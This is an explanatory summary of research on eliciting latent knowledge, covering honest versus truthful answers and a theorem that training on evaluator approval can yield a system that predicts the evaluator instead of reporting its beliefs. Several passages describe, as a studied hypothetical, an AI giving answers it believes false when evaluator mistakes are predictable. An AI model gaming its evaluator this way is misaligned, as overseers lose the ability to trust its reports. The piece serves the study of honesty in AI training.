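If an agent can answer questions, an observer could ask it what it believes. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study whether developers can train an AI system to answer such questions honestly, including when they can't check the answers. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in 2021.

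Friedl and colleagues use two causal influence diagrams, a true one and a subjective one that represents the system's beliefs. A variable is latent for an agent making a decision if no information link runs from it to that decision. For example, the infection is latent for the clinic's doctors. Some variables are also latent for developers, and the system may know more about these variables than the developers do, either because it observes more or has a better model.

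The system's hidden knowledge about a variable Y is the probability it gives to each value of Y, according to its subjective diagram and what it has observed. An answer y is honest if no other value is more probable:

$$P_{\text{subjective}}(Y=y\mid \mathrm{pa}_D)\;\geq\;P_{\text{subjective}}(Y=\hat{y}\mid \mathrm{pa}_D)\quad\text{for every }\hat{y}$$

where $\mathrm{pa}_D$ stands for what the system observes before answering. An answer is truthful if Y really has the value y. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken call is honest but not truthful.

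Developers usually can't see a system's beliefs, so they reward answers that seem true. Suppose they train a system to judge whether code is correct, and an engineer scores its answers. In training, the code is simple enough that the engineer is always right. Later, the system gets code with subtle bugs that the engineer would miss.

A system that reports its own best judgement would get a perfect score in training, but so would one that predicts what the engineer would say. The two systems could have the same correct model of the code and the engineer. Their goals differ, but this affects their answers only when the engineer is wrong.

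Friedl and colleagues' main theorem generalizes this example. Suppose the evaluator never makes a mistake in the training conditions but would make some in others. If the training method doesn't distinguish between agents that choose optimally in training, it may produce one that predicts the evaluator instead of an honest one. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is, only that developers can't be certain of avoiding it.

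If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the system can predict them, the system can get the highest score only by being dishonest, that is, by sometimes giving answers it believes are false.

The robust-agents theorem doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes that the observer already knows the agent's goal. But Friedl and colleagues use it to prove that a system's honest answer to a question will be true if its observations are enough to settle the question and its regret is low enough. Like the theorem, this result and the one about predictable mistakes are limited to decisions that affect the utility only directly. Friedl and colleagues note that Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan partly removed this limit from the theorem in 2025.

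Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the system think in terms of the same variables, that the system makes no mistakes about what it observes, and that each question clearly asks for the value of one variable. Dropping these assumptions would make honest answers harder to define and wouldn't help produce them. The assumption that the evaluator would be wrong in some conditions is also hard to avoid, because the problem arises when a system knows more than the people checking its answers.

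The assumption to drop is therefore indifference. Friedl and colleagues call a training method indifferent between two agents if, as far as the developers know, it could produce either one. Real training methods may well favour some agents over others that perform equally well, but this helps only if the developers know that their method favours honest agents.

They could try to make it do so by using evidence other than the system's answers. Friedl and colleagues don't offer a solution, but they suggest basing feedback on interpretability methods, which examine a system's internal computations. In the code example, such a method would have to distinguish what the system believes about the code from what it believes the engineer will say. That would be difficult to learn from the training examples alone, because the two beliefs agree on all of them.
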